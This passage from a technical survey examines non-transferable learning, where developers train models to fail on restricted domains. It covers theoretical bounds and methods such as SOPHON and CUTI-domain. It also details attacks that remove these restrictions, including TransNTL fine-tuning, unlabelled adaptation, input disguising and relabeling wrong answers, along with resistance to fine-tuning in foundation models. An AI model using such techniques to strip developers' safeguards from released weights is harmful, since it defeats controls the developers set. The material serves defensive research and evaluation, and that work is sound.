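
$$d_{JS}(Y_A, Y_R) \geq d_{JS}(Z_A, Z_R).$$

Then every last layer $h$ on those features satisfies

$$\varepsilon_A(h) + \varepsilon_R(h) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d_{JS}(Y_A, Y_R) - d_{JS}(Z_A, Z_R)\right]^2.$$

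The last layer receives nothing but the features, so its answers cannot differ more between the domains than the features do. A predictor with error $\varepsilon$ gives answers whose distribution is within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the distribution of right answers. Going from the right answers in A to the predictions in A, then to the predictions in R and the right answers in R, the triangle inequality gives

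$$d_{JS}(Y_A, Y_R) \leq \sqrt{\varepsilon_A(h)} + d_{JS}(Z_A, Z_R) + \sqrt{\varepsilon_R(h)}.$$

The sum of the two roots is at most $\sqrt{2(\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_R)}$. Substituting this, moving the feature distance across and squaring gives the theorem.

Suppose the right answer is 1 for 10% of A inputs and 90% of R inputs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two answer distributions is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531, where 0.469 bits is the entropy of a 10–90 split, and the distance is $\sqrt{0.531} = 0.729$. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the errors on A and R must add up to at least 0.531/2, or about 0.27. This calculation uses base-2 logarithms, and using natural logarithms by mistake would give 0.18.

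The bound can be far from tight. With identical features, the last layer answers 1 equally often in both domains, while the share of inputs whose right answer is 1 differs by 80 percentage points, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.80. In *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a bound of this kind for cases such as loan applicants who change their behaviour in response to a classifier. Their bound uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The larger of the two errors is at least half the amount by which the distance between the two domains' right answers exceeds the distance between their predictions. Here those distances are 0.80 and 0, so the larger error must be at least 0.40.

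Non-transferable learning often pushes the features of A and R apart, so the theorem's precondition no longer holds. In the 10–90 example, the theorem stops applying once the feature distance exceeds 0.729. If the developer separates the features completely, their distance is 1, which is also the maximum distance between two label distributions.

The bound needs the precondition because squaring makes a negative difference positive. In the interval example, half the right answers are 1 in each domain, so the label distance is 0. The inputs never overlap, so their distance is 1. If we ignored the precondition and treated the raw inputs as features, we would conclude that the errors in the two domains add up to at least 0.5. But the classifier that answers 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain.

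The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the digit readers either. MNIST-M reuses MNIST's digits, so each digit is about as common in one collection as in the other. The label distance is therefore close to 0, and the bound is either close to 0 or inapplicable, whatever the developer does to the features.

Even where the theorem applies, it bounds only the sum of the errors on A and R, and an attacker may care about just one of them. In the 10–90 example, a last layer that always answers 1 gets 90% of A wrong but only 10% of R. The attacker can use that layer for R and keep the original one for A. The bound doesn't cover this, because even the version Zhao and colleagues prove for models with a separate feature map for each domain requires both domains to share a last layer.

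A variation on their interval example shifts every A input up by 1 and every R input down by 1, so that both domains lie between 0 and 1. The correct label is then 1 only above 0.5 in A and only below 0.5 in R. Every last layer's errors on the two domains add up to 1, so $\lambda_\varphi$, the joint error on these features, is 1. Yet a last layer fitted to R alone makes no mistakes there. A large $\lambda_\varphi$ shows that no single last layer does well on both domains, but it doesn't rule out one that does well on R.

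They trained networks to make the features of two digit datasets indistinguishable, using pairs drawn from MNIST, USPS (postal digits) and SVHN (house numbers). Digit frequencies differ between these datasets. Accuracy on the second dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy on the first kept improving. This fits the theorem, though they did not calculate the bound for these ten-class tasks. It also suggests that the theorem is better suited to restrictions that merge features than to the more common ones that separate them.

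### Learners that have no labels from R

Other results seem at first to offer the developer much more. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies what a learner needs, beyond labelled examples from A and unlabelled inputs from R, to do well on R. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that both domains share one labelling rule.

The original theorem guarantees success if the divergence and $\lambda$ are both small, but neither condition is enough alone. When only one is assumed, there are input distributions for which every learner of this kind can fail, however many examples it receives. For any given learner, some labelling rule compatible with the assumptions makes its error on R at least 0.5 with probability at least 0.5.

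The interval rules can illustrate the argument for a small $\lambda$. A stays as it was, but the right answers in R are now either all 1 or all 0. The interval from −0.5 to 2 is perfect on both domains if they are all 1, and the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is perfect on both if they are all 0, so $\lambda$ is 0 either way. The learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever predictor it returns, its errors on R in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

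The proof makes the divergence small by placing A inputs at odd multiples of a tiny step and R inputs at even multiples. Rules with a single threshold can hardly separate these interleaved points, so the divergence is close to 0. The labels on A still don't determine whether the R inputs are all labelled 0 or all labelled 1.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the task can remain hard under much more favourable assumptions. As Redko and colleagues restate the theorem, the domains share a labelling rule, the divergence is 0, and every input is at least half as likely in A as in R. The learner also knows that the right answer in R is either always 0 or always 1. To achieve an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\varepsilon + \delta < \frac{1}{2}$, it may still need a total of at least

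$$\sqrt{(1 - 2(\varepsilon + \delta))\,|X|}$$

examples, where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs.

A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose A contains every input equally often, a random half of the inputs are labelled 1 and the rest 0, and R consists of just one of those halves. The learner can tell which half only if an input in its R sample also appears in its labelled A sample. As with shared birthdays, such a match becomes likely only when the samples reach about the square root of the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images 28 pixels square, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, the formula gives about $10^{118}$ examples. Requiring labels to change gradually from one input to the next does not remove the problem, since the number of examples needed can still grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

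These numbers do not apply to an attack on a restricted model. The theorems show that each learner has some labelling rule on which it does badly, but R's labelling rule is fixed, and the attacker may already know a good deal about it, such as what a 3 looks like. The attacker also has the released model, which the developer often trained using R labels. If that model answers every R input with the right label plus one, it contains information that the learner in the theorems lacks.

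Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the worst labelling rule with an average over plausible ones. They assume a known probability distribution over pairs of domains and labelling rules, and let $U$ be the average uncertainty, in bits, about the label of an R input after the learner has seen its samples. With $k > 2$ labels, every learner's expected error on R, given those samples, is at least

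$$\frac{U - 1}{\log_2(k - 1)}.$$

If the samples leave all ten digits equally likely, $U$ is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ and the error is at least 2.32/3.17 = 0.73. This bound is closer to what a developer would want, because it averages over cases instead of picking the worst. But the developer would have to specify what the attacker already knows and include the released model in what the attacker has seen. For someone who can already recognise digits, $U$ is close to 0 and the bound is worthless.

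Labels from R remove the obstacle. In both impossibility constructions, and in the favourable case of Ben-David and Urner, the learner only has to decide whether the R labels are all 0 or all 1, so one labelled R input is enough. Real tasks need more labels, but the same principle applies. Redko and colleagues give a bound for learners that train on a mixture of labelled examples from both domains. When the learner relies on R labels alone, the divergence and $\lambda$ both drop out of the bound. The same applies to an attacker who fine-tunes on labelled R data, however far apart the developer has pushed the two domains.

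## How does non-transferable learning degrade a model, and does the degradation survive attack?

Non-transferable learning makes a network fail on R by rewarding its errors there during training, usually while pushing its features for R away from those for A. Researchers have found this failure easy to produce and fairly easy to undo. In the broadest benchmark to date, one attack recovered much of the lost accuracy for all five methods tested, without using any R images.

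### The original objective

Wang and colleagues treat a network as a feature extractor $\varphi$ with a classifier on top. Let $L_A$ and $L_R$ be the average losses on the two domains. For an image with one right label, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to that label. Their first version of the objective was to minimise

$$L_A - \min(1,\; 0.1\,L_R).$$

This lowers the loss on A and raises the loss on R. The cap of 1 keeps the R term from dominating the A term.

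Wang and colleagues saw a weakness in this version. Training could satisfy it by changing only the classifier, leaving the features of the two domains alike. Anyone with a few labelled R images could then easily retrain the classifier. They therefore multiplied the R loss by a distance between the features:

$$L_{\mathrm{NTL}} = L_A - \min(1,\; 0.1\,L_R\,L_{\mathrm{dis}}), \qquad L_{\mathrm{dis}} = \min(1,\; 0.1\,\mathrm{MMD}).$$

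MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. It compares how similar features are within each domain with how similar they are across the two:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{z,z' \sim A}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}_{z,z' \sim R}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim A,\, z' \sim R}[k(z,z')], \qquad k(z,z') = e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}.$$

The similarity $k$ is 1 for two identical features and approaches 0 as the features move apart. MMD is 0 when both domains have the same distribution of features. It approaches its maximum of 2 when each domain's features shrink to a single point and the two points are far apart.

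Because the objective multiplies the error on R by the MMD, errors on R don't improve it while the features of A and R coincide, so training has to separate the domains. The objective also favours failures that collapse the features of R into one cluster, because these give a higher MMD. Suppose the features of A form ten tight, distant clusters, one for each digit. Two random A images fall in the same cluster a tenth of the time, so the first term of the MMD is 0.1. If the features of R form ten more clusters, the MMD is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If they all fall into one new cluster, it is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1.

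Trained networks behave much as this calculation suggests. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) describes R data as landing in a distinct cluster far from A. Hong, Shen and Liu, in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, found that restricted networks gave every R image the same label with extreme confidence. The caps do little to limit that confidence, because $L_{\mathrm{dis}}$ cannot exceed 0.2 with MMD as defined above. The outer cap therefore takes effect only once $L_R$ reaches 50, when the network already gives the right label a probability of about $10^{-22}$.

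### What the theorems establish

Wang and colleagues derived their objective from the information bottleneck, a theory for judging features by the information they carry. Let $x$ be an image, $z$ its features, $y$ its label and $n$ the domain it comes from. The mutual information $I(z;n)$ is the number of bits of information that the features carry about the domain. Features that transfer well carry little information about $n$, so Wang and colleagues wanted $I(z;n)$ to be large.

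Their first result is an upper limit:

$$I(z;n) \leq I(z;x) - I(z;y \mid n).$$

The features depend only on the image, so they cannot contain more information about the label and domain together than about the image. Splitting the joint information into $I(z;n) + I(z;y \mid n)$ gives the inequality. If the features contain less information about the labels, the upper bound on $I(z;n)$ rises.

Raising the upper limit on $I(z;n)$ need not raise $I(z;n)$ itself, as with the domain adaptation bound, and the limit here is usually above $I(z;n)$ already. With two equally common domains, $I(z;n)$ cannot exceed 1 bit. If a network gives each of 60,000 digit images its own features, $I(z;x)$ is 15.9 bits. The features can reveal at most 3.3 bits about which of the ten digits an image shows, so the limit is at least 12.6 bits.

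The second result is that $I(z;y)$ falls as the loss rises. Its proof assumes that the classes are balanced, that predictions stay spread over the labels, and that the features carry no information about the label beyond what the network's prediction carries. A network that labels every R image with the correct digit plus one is a counterexample to this result. It is always wrong and its loss can be arbitrarily large, yet its predictions carry the full 3.3 bits of information about the label. The networks that give all R images the same label violate the assumption that predictions stay spread.

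The third result states that $I(z;n)$ increases if MMD increases "to saturation", meaning that at least one of MMD's three terms improves and none gets worse. The proof assumes that each domain's features are symmetric around a single central peak. This assumption fits badly with a working classifier, whose A features form a separate cluster for each class. The conclusion is still plausible, since pushing two sets of features apart normally makes them easier to distinguish.

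Even if all the assumptions held, the theorems would show only that the features reveal the domain. They set no minimum error on R, even before an attack.

### When the developer has no sample of R

The objective needs images from R, which a developer may not have. In that case, Wang and colleagues replace them with synthetic images based on A. They train a generator to produce images that look like A and carry a chosen label, then retrain it to move its output away from A. A second network must still recognise the label, so the new images keep their meaning. They move the output to five preset distances, and in four directions by freezing different parts of the generator.

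With MNIST-M as the allowed domain, this method cut accuracy on MNIST from 97.0% to 14.7%, although training used no MNIST images as R. That is close to the 11.7% that Wang and colleagues reached with real MNIST images. The method worked less well when the allowed domain was SYN-D, a set of computer-generated digits. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 60.4% to 39.2%, compared with 10.7% when training used real MNIST images.

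The reversed bound applies here, with a synthetic domain as R and the real one as N. If the divergence and joint error between the two domains are small, a model that fails on the synthetic images will also fail on the real ones. But a developer who has never seen the real domain cannot check whether either quantity is small.

Later methods use simpler stand-ins. H-NTL blurs, sharpens or recolours images from A, and DSO trains against the worst case in a set of distributions around A.

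### How later methods differ

Hong and colleagues sort the later methods by whether they act on the network's outputs or its features. CUTI-domain, which acts on outputs, redraws R images in the visual style of A and maximises the loss on both the original and redrawn images, so the network learns to fail even on R images that resemble A. H-NTL uses a statistical model to separate an image's content from its style, then trains the network to rely on content for A and style for R. If style is independent of content, the network's answers on R reveal little about the right label. H-NTL also gives the network a definite target to fit on R, and Hong and colleagues note that methods with such a target converge better than those that simply maximise a loss.

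UNTL and NTP both act on a model's features. UNTL restricts text classifiers and needs no R labels. It increases the MMD between the domains' features and trains those features so that an auxiliary classifier can tell the domains apart. NTP moves the average features of the R classes closer together and spreads out the features within each class. It also raises the R loss directly.

In the feature version of the domain adaptation bound, UNTL increases the divergence $d_\varphi$, while NTP tries to increase the joint error $\lambda_\varphi$ by making the R classes hard for any last layer to separate. An attacker who refits only the last layer may therefore have more trouble with NTP than with UNTL, but retraining all the weights replaces $\varphi$ in both cases.

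SOPHON simulates that retraining in advance. Deng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the network on R for up to 50 steps and measure its loss on other R images after each step. They then adjust the original weights to raise those losses. The simulations use learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ and several batch sizes. They alternate with ordinary training on A, which preserves the permitted ability. The exact adjustment requires second derivatives, so Deng and colleagues use a first-order approximation that takes less computation.

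Maximising the usual cross-entropy loss made this training unstable, because its gradient grows as the model's answers get worse. Deng and colleagues tried two replacement losses whose gradients shrink instead. The first uses R labels and penalises probability on the right answer, so it can suppress one task, such as guessing race from a photograph, and leave other tasks on the same photographs intact. The second pushes the outputs towards equal probabilities and needs no labels, but it suppresses every classification task on those images.

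SOPHON's resistance over 20 epochs did not always last. Runs with adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight, had begun to make progress by then, so Deng and colleagues continued them for another 30 epochs. Accuracy on R reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta. With Adagrad it averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 32 points over five runs, so some runs probably reached high accuracy while others remained low.

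The two successful attacks finished 10.1 and 13.4 points above training from scratch, which implies that training from scratch reached about 65%. The attacks took 40 to 50 epochs, about ten times as long as training from scratch. An attacker who needs only 65% would therefore do better to train from scratch, but one who wants 75% still gains from the released model, because training from scratch on the same data levels off below that.

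### An attack that needs only allowed data

In early tests, non-transferable learning appeared to resist attack. Wang and colleagues trained networks to fail on images with a faint added pattern, so that an owner could recognise a stolen copy by its errors. They then applied six watermark-removal methods, and accuracy on the patterned images never rose above 16.3%. But those attacks used clean A images, which the networks already classified well, so they provided little training signal to change how the networks handled other images.

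Hong, Shen and Liu noticed that the restriction affects far more than R. They took MNIST as the allowed domain and MNIST-M as the restricted one, then tested the networks on MNIST images with added noise. At a moderate noise level, an ordinary network classified 95.6% of images correctly, compared with 66.1% for the original method's network and 9.1% for CUTI-domain's. The restricted networks tended to give noisy images the same label that they gave R images. Legitimate users may therefore get wrong labels when their images are noisy, and an attacker can use noisy images as a substitute for R.

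The TransNTL attack fine-tunes the network to treat distorted A images like the clean originals, and favours weights around which the loss changes slowly. Plots of the loss had suggested that restricted networks sit in a sharp valley for A and a much flatter one for R, which would explain why the bad behaviour spreads so widely. The evidence for this explanation is only a few plots, but the attack works whether or not the explanation is correct.

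When CIFAR-10 was the allowed domain and STL-10 the restricted one, plain fine-tuning on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 data left accuracy on STL-10 at about 10%. With the same data, TransNTL raised that accuracy to 49.7% for the original method and 62.3% for CUTI-domain. An ordinary network reached 68.5%. Most of the gain came from matching predictions on distorted and clean images. On patterned images from VisDA, a dataset of everyday objects, TransNTL raised CUTI-domain's accuracy from 17.6% to 89.3%.

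Hong, Shen and Liu also built a defence by training the network from the start to classify distorted A images correctly. With this defence, CUTI-domain's accuracy on STL-10 stayed at 10.0% after TransNTL. On VisDA, accuracy on R still rose from 7.0% to 23.6%, about two-thirds of the 34.0% that an ordinary network achieved. Both tests used the attack that the defence was designed to stop, so they don't show how well it would resist fine-tuning on R.

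### The NTLBench comparison

Hong and colleagues built a benchmark, NTLBench, to compare methods under the same conditions. It covers nine groups of image datasets and five methods: the original one, CUTI-domain, its successor CUPI-domain, H-NTL and SOPHON. Of its fifteen attacks, five fine-tune on A, four fine-tune on labelled R images, and six adapt the network with unlabelled R images.

Averaged over the nine groups, an ordinary network scored 83.0% on A and 43.0% on R. The restrictions lowered accuracy on A by 4.0 points (H-NTL) to 13.4 points (CUPI-domain). The losses on A were larger on the harder datasets. On DomainNet, whose domains include photographs and drawings, accuracy on A fell from 45.6% to 7.6% with the original method and to 0.8% with CUPI-domain. The gap condition cannot have made such large losses unavoidable, because H-NTL scored 33.3% on A and only 2.1% on R with the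 same architecture. More likely, training with the other two methods failed to find a better network that the architecture allowed.

Hong and colleagues report the attacks for CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Each attack used a tenth of the relevant training data and ran for up to 50 epochs. An unrestricted network trained on A scored 65.7% on R, where random guessing gives about 10%. If a column covers several attacks, the table shows the best result.

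| Accuracy on R (%) | At release | Plain fine-tuning on A | TransNTL | Unlabelled R data | All weights, R labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 9.9 | 10.0 | 44.3 | 52.8 | 37.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 10.9 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 15.9 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 16.2 | 63.7 | 42.1 | 53.3 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 38.1 | 60.1 | 56.7 | 72.9 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 11.4 | 60.6 | 43.6 | 58.4 |

TransNTL raised accuracy on R to within six points of the ordinary network's for four of the five methods, and accuracy on A stayed above 81% throughout. The original method resisted TransNTL best, but an attack using unlabelled R images weakened its restriction more.

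SOPHON was much weaker here than in Deng and colleagues' tests. Accuracy on A was only 69.5% at release, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary network, and accuracy on R was already well above chance. The restriction may have trained poorly in this setting. Another possible reason is that A and R share their classes in NTLBench, whereas Deng and colleagues restricted classes other than those the network was meant to recognise. When the classes are the same, the features the network needs for A also help it on R. The choice of architecture probably doesn't explain everything, because Deng and colleagues also tested a network from the VGG family, which NTLBench uses, and it reached only 18.0% after twenty epochs.

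### Why unlabelled data sometimes beat labels

Attackers without labels did better than attackers with them, which seems odd. Unlabelled adaptation reached 52.8% on the original method and 63.8% on CUTI-domain, while full fine-tuning with labels reached 37.8% and 15.9%.

The labelled attack seems to have failed on these two networks because it damaged what they had already learned. When attackers fine-tuned all the weights on labelled R images, without resetting the last layer, accuracy on A fell to 13.9% and 10.1%. The CUTI-domain network ended up near chance on both domains, so it had apparently lost its ability to classify anything. PLUE, the successful unlabelled attack, kept accuracy on A at 71.5% and 76.1%. For the other three methods, the best labelled attack left accuracy on A above 50%, and labelled data beat unlabelled data by 11 to 16 points.

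The extreme confidence of the restricted networks may have caused the collapse. Deng and colleagues show that the gradient of cross-entropy at the output is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. A network that confidently gives every R image the same wrong label therefore gets a nearly maximal gradient from almost every example, mostly in the same direction. The VGG network in NTLBench also lacked batch normalisation, which keeps internal values within a steady range, so large updates could more easily wreck it. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

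Two of the other attacks that use unlabelled data, AdaContrast and DIFO, also made the networks collapse, leaving those trained with the original method or CUTI-domain at 9% to 10% accuracy on both domains.

The 15.9% for CUTI-domain therefore looks more like a failed training run than evidence of a strong restriction. An attacker who noticed the collapse could try smaller steps. Deng and colleagues used another architecture and more R data, and in their experiment a network restricted by the original method reached 84.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

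The figures for unlabelled data somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because picking the best of six attacks requires labels to score them, and an attacker without labels might pick a bad one. An attacker who settled on PLUE in advance would have reached between 20.1% and 63.8%, depending on the restriction. Even so, these results contradict Wang and colleagues, who expected such adaptation to be ineffective against their method.

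### Resistance or plain difficulty?

The comparison with 65.7% shows how much accuracy on R the restriction removed and how much the attacker recovered. To judge the attacks against the from-scratch ceiling, we would need a fresh network trained on the same tenth of R, a baseline NTLBench does not report.

As a rough guide, the networks that Deng and colleagues trained from scratch reached 46.3% on STL-10 and 62.7% on CIFAR-10, using half of each training set. With a tenth of the data, such a network would probably do worse, though the architectures differ and NTLBench ran for more epochs. SOPHON's 72.9% is therefore probably above the from-scratch level, which would mean the released network helped the attacker. The original method's 37.8% could be above or below that level.

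The missing baseline matters less for the unlabelled attacks. A fresh network given only unlabelled images might sort them into groups, but it could not tell which group to label "ship" and which "truck", so its expected accuracy is about 10%. Nearly all of what the attacker recovered must therefore have come from the released network, unless the attack used outside knowledge. DIFO, which gave the best result on H-NTL, uses a separate vision-language model, but another method, SHOT, reached 41.9% without one.

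TransNTL needs a different baseline, a fresh network trained on the same tenth of A and tested on R. NTLBench doesn't include this baseline either, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the recovered accuracy an attacker could have reached by training on the A data alone.

### How the attacks fit the theory

Domain adaptation theory correctly describes the restricted networks at release. CUTI-domain's errors on A and R differed by 0.744, so the joint error on its features plus half the divergence between its features for A and R had to total at least that much. After TransNTL, the errors differed by 0.203, slightly less than the 0.225 for an ordinary network. The attack changed the features, so the earlier lower bound no longer applied. The new gap is compatible with a smaller feature divergence, a smaller joint error or both, and the accuracies alone don't determine which.

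The input version of the theorem does not depend on the weights, so it is consistent with both the restricted network and the repaired one. After fine-tuning on labelled R images, the SOPHON network even scored higher on the restricted domain R (72.9%) than on the allowed domain A (68.0%).

An attacker can also change the input images without changing the network's weights. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, altered R inputs before passing them to restricted networks. Using 1% of the A samples, they raised accuracy on R by up to 55.7 percentage points. A developer who keeps the weights private is therefore still vulnerable to this attack.

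For this attack, the original theorem works in the attacker's favour. Let $R'$ be the collection of altered images with their correct labels. The network is unchanged, so

$$\varepsilon_{R'}(h) \leq \varepsilon_A(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_A, D_{R'}) + \lambda_{AR'}.$$

If the alterations preserve the images' meaning and make them hard to distinguish from A, the right-hand side is small, and a network that is accurate on A will also be accurate on the altered images. For deep networks, the computed bound would rarely be small enough to prove that accuracy carries over. Still, a network that works on A has to work on anything sufficiently like A, so a developer cannot remove this weakness without damaging the permitted ability.

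### Work since mid-2025

Some recent variants aim for flexibility or efficiency rather than resistance to attack. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorize-on-Demand*, let the owner of a vision-language model change the authorised domains after release, where earlier methods fixed them during training. Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Early-Exit Networks for Efficient Non-Transferable Learning*, try to make training and use more efficient. They also criticise the usual practice of running both domains through one shared, fixed set of layers.

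Resistance to fine-tuning has been harder to extend to larger systems. *Patronus* (2025), a defence for text-to-image models, argues that earlier work focused on simple classification and does not carry over readily to models with many components and extensive pretraining. Deng and colleagues did test SOPHON on a small image generator, though it was far simpler than a commercial text-to-image system. After twenty epochs of fine-tuning on faces, the SOPHON-treated generator's error was 0.705, against 0.479 for a fresh generator.

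*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) moves the defence into pretraining. The developer selects a sparse subset of a language model's weights early in training, concentrates further training on it, and releases all the weights without revealing the subset. Someone who knows the subset can fine-tune it normally. Anyone else has to update all the weights, which makes training less stable and, across the paper's benchmarks, reduced the gains from fine-tuning. The method hinders unauthorised fine-tuning on any task, so it has no particular R. Its protection could weaken if an attacker worked out which weights are in the subset.

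In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) ask when a developer can make fine-tuning slow on harmful tasks while keeping the model useful for other tasks. Their theory covers linear models and uses the condition number of the Hessian, which is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. When this ratio is large, a step small enough to be stable in the direction of largest curvature makes little progress in the direction of smallest curvature, so gradient descent can take many steps. Unlike the divergence between domains, the condition number directly affects how fast an attacker can train the model.

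## Can relabeling turn a degraded model's wrong answers into right ones?

Relabeling works whenever a model's answers still vary with the true label in some regular way. Error on R doesn't measure this regularity. An attacker can sometimes recover every correct label from a model that gets every image wrong. Relabeling may not help at all with a model that is right a tenth of the time, because its answers may be unrelated to the true labels.

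### Error and information

With two labels, swapping a classifier's answers changes its error from $\varepsilon$ to $1 - \varepsilon$, so an error of 0.9 becomes 0.1. The highest error a developer can force on an attacker who is willing to swap is therefore 0.5.

A digit network that always answers "true label plus one" (and 0 for a 9) has 0% accuracy, but an attacker can repair it without knowing the rule. With one correctly labelled example of each digit, the attacker can work out what each answer stands for and relabel it. A network that answers 7 to everything has 10% accuracy on balanced classes, and renaming its one answer doesn't change that accuracy.

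A better measure of degradation is the lowest error that any relabeling achieves:

$$\varepsilon^{\mathrm{rel}}_R(h) = \min_{\pi} \Pr_{x \sim D_R}[\pi(h(x)) \neq f_R(x)],$$

where $\pi$ is any rule that replaces each answer with a label. To find the best $\pi$, the attacker takes each answer in turn and looks up which true label most often goes with it. The table applies this to five imaginary networks with ten balanced classes. Its last column gives the mutual information between the network's answer and the true label, out of a possible 3.32 bits.

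| Behaviour on R | Accuracy | Accuracy after best relabeling | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the true label plus one | 0% | 100% | 3.32 |
| Right 46% of the time, otherwise plus one | 46% | 54% | 2.33 |
| Right 46% of the time, otherwise a random wrong label | 46% | 46% | 0.61 |
| Always a random wrong label | 0% | 11% | 0.15 |
| Always the same label | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The two networks have the same accuracy, 46%, but one's answers carry nearly four times as much information. An answer of 4 from that network means the digit is a 3 or a 4, while the same answer from the other leaves all ten digits possible.

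### Training on shifted labels

Wang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization*, trained networks on "true label plus one". Their method, DSO, needs no images from R. It trains on A with correct labels and on a reweighted version of A with shifted labels. The reweighted version stands in for nearby domains. With MNIST-M as the allowed domain, DSO cut accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 46%, according to *Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization* (2023). Accuracy alone doesn't show which of the two 46% rows the network resembles.

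Wang, Chi and colleagues gave two reasons not to worry that an attacker could undo the shift. Users don't know the rule, and a developer could replace it with randomly chosen wrong labels, which they call irreversible.

Keeping the relabeling rule secret offers little protection. If the network follows the rule without exception, an attacker who suspects a shift needs one labelled image to find its size, and nine are enough to identify any one-to-one rule. If the network sometimes breaks the rule, the attacker needs more examples to find the most common pairing.

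Training on random wrong labels protects against an attacker who sees only the network's top answer and renames it. But many attackers can also see the probabilities, including anyone with the weights. In this training, the right label never appears and each of the other nine appears equally often, so the best fit gives the right label a probability of 0 and each of the others 1/9. The attacker can therefore find the right label by picking the least likely one.

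Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*, prove a more general result. They study how to train a classifier when people have said only what each image does not show. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that an image of class $i$ receives the wrong label $j$, and assume that this depends only on the class. If $p(x)$ lists the true label probabilities for an image, the wrong-label probabilities are

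$$\bar p(x) = T^{\top} p(x).$$

If $T$ is invertible, a classifier trained only on wrong labels, with its loss adjusted for $T$, has the same optimum as one trained on correct labels. $T$ is invertible for "plus one" and for uniformly random wrong labels. In the random case with ten classes, $p_j = 1 - 9\bar p_j$.

The attacker has to estimate $T$, which takes few correct labels. Yu and colleagues suggest about ten clear examples per class, and *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) describes two to five as common practice. It is unknown how well this attack would work on the model in the DSO experiment with random labels, because a real network will fit the ideal probabilities imperfectly and the experiment measured only accuracy. Still, other researchers routinely train good classifiers from such labels, so "irreversible" is the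 wrong word for them.

In general, labels that are always wrong still reveal something about the true class. A labelling rule reveals nothing only if it treats every class alike, which makes all the rows of $T$ the same. If the rule is also never right, the diagonal of $T$ is zero, so identical rows would make every entry zero. This is impossible because each row adds up to 1. When the classes are balanced, a model that reveals nothing must be right at the chance rate.

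This affects the choice of training target. One SOPHON loss penalises the right answer, and a network can reach its minimum only by ruling out the right label on every image, which requires information about that label. The other loss that Deng and colleagues tried avoids this because its target is equal probabilities for all labels, which contain no information about the right one. But a network can produce equal probabilities by setting its last layer to zero and leaving its features unchanged.

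A variant of DSO for developers with unlabelled R images sets the training target by shifting the network's current answer instead of the true label. Once the network has learned to answer 4 where it used to answer 3, the target becomes 5, so the final answers may not follow any fixed rule. The *Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization* reports accuracies of 7% to 10% for nearly all pairs of digit collections. On MNIST-M, with the computer-generated digits of SYN-D as the allowed domain, accuracy is 1%. This is too low to be chance, so it doesn't show that the restriction is the strongest of the set. If the classes are balanced, some relabeling must reach at least 11% accuracy, and it could reach far more.

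### From answers to features

An attacker with the weights can fit a new last layer to the features $\varphi$ instead of renaming the outputs. The corresponding measure is the lowest error over the set $G$ of possible last layers:

$$\min_{g \in G} \varepsilon_R(g \circ \varphi).$$

Reordering the outputs of a last layer gives another last layer, so this error is never higher than the best one-to-one relabeling achieves.

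Rosati and colleagues point out that if the mutual information between features and labels is zero, no decoder of the features can beat a guess based on how common each label is. Poor performance by a single final layer is much weaker evidence that the features lack information about the labels, since another decoder might do better.

The trouble with mutual information is that it almost never reaches zero in practice. If every image in a collection has distinct features, a lookup table can turn features into labels, so the features carry the full 3.32 bits of label information however scrambled they are. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about encrypted messages, which contain all of an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

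They therefore count only the information that a limited set of predictors, $V$, can extract. Let $H_V(Y \mid Z)$ be the lowest average value of $-\log p$ that any member of $V$ achieves when it sees the features $Z$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the right label. Let $H_V(Y)$ be the lowest value without the features. The usable information is

$$I_V(Z \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid Z).$$

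Usable information equals ordinary mutual information when $V$ contains every possible predictor. When $V$ is the set of last layers, it measures how much someone could gain by refitting the last layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that features that encode the label in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but low usable information.

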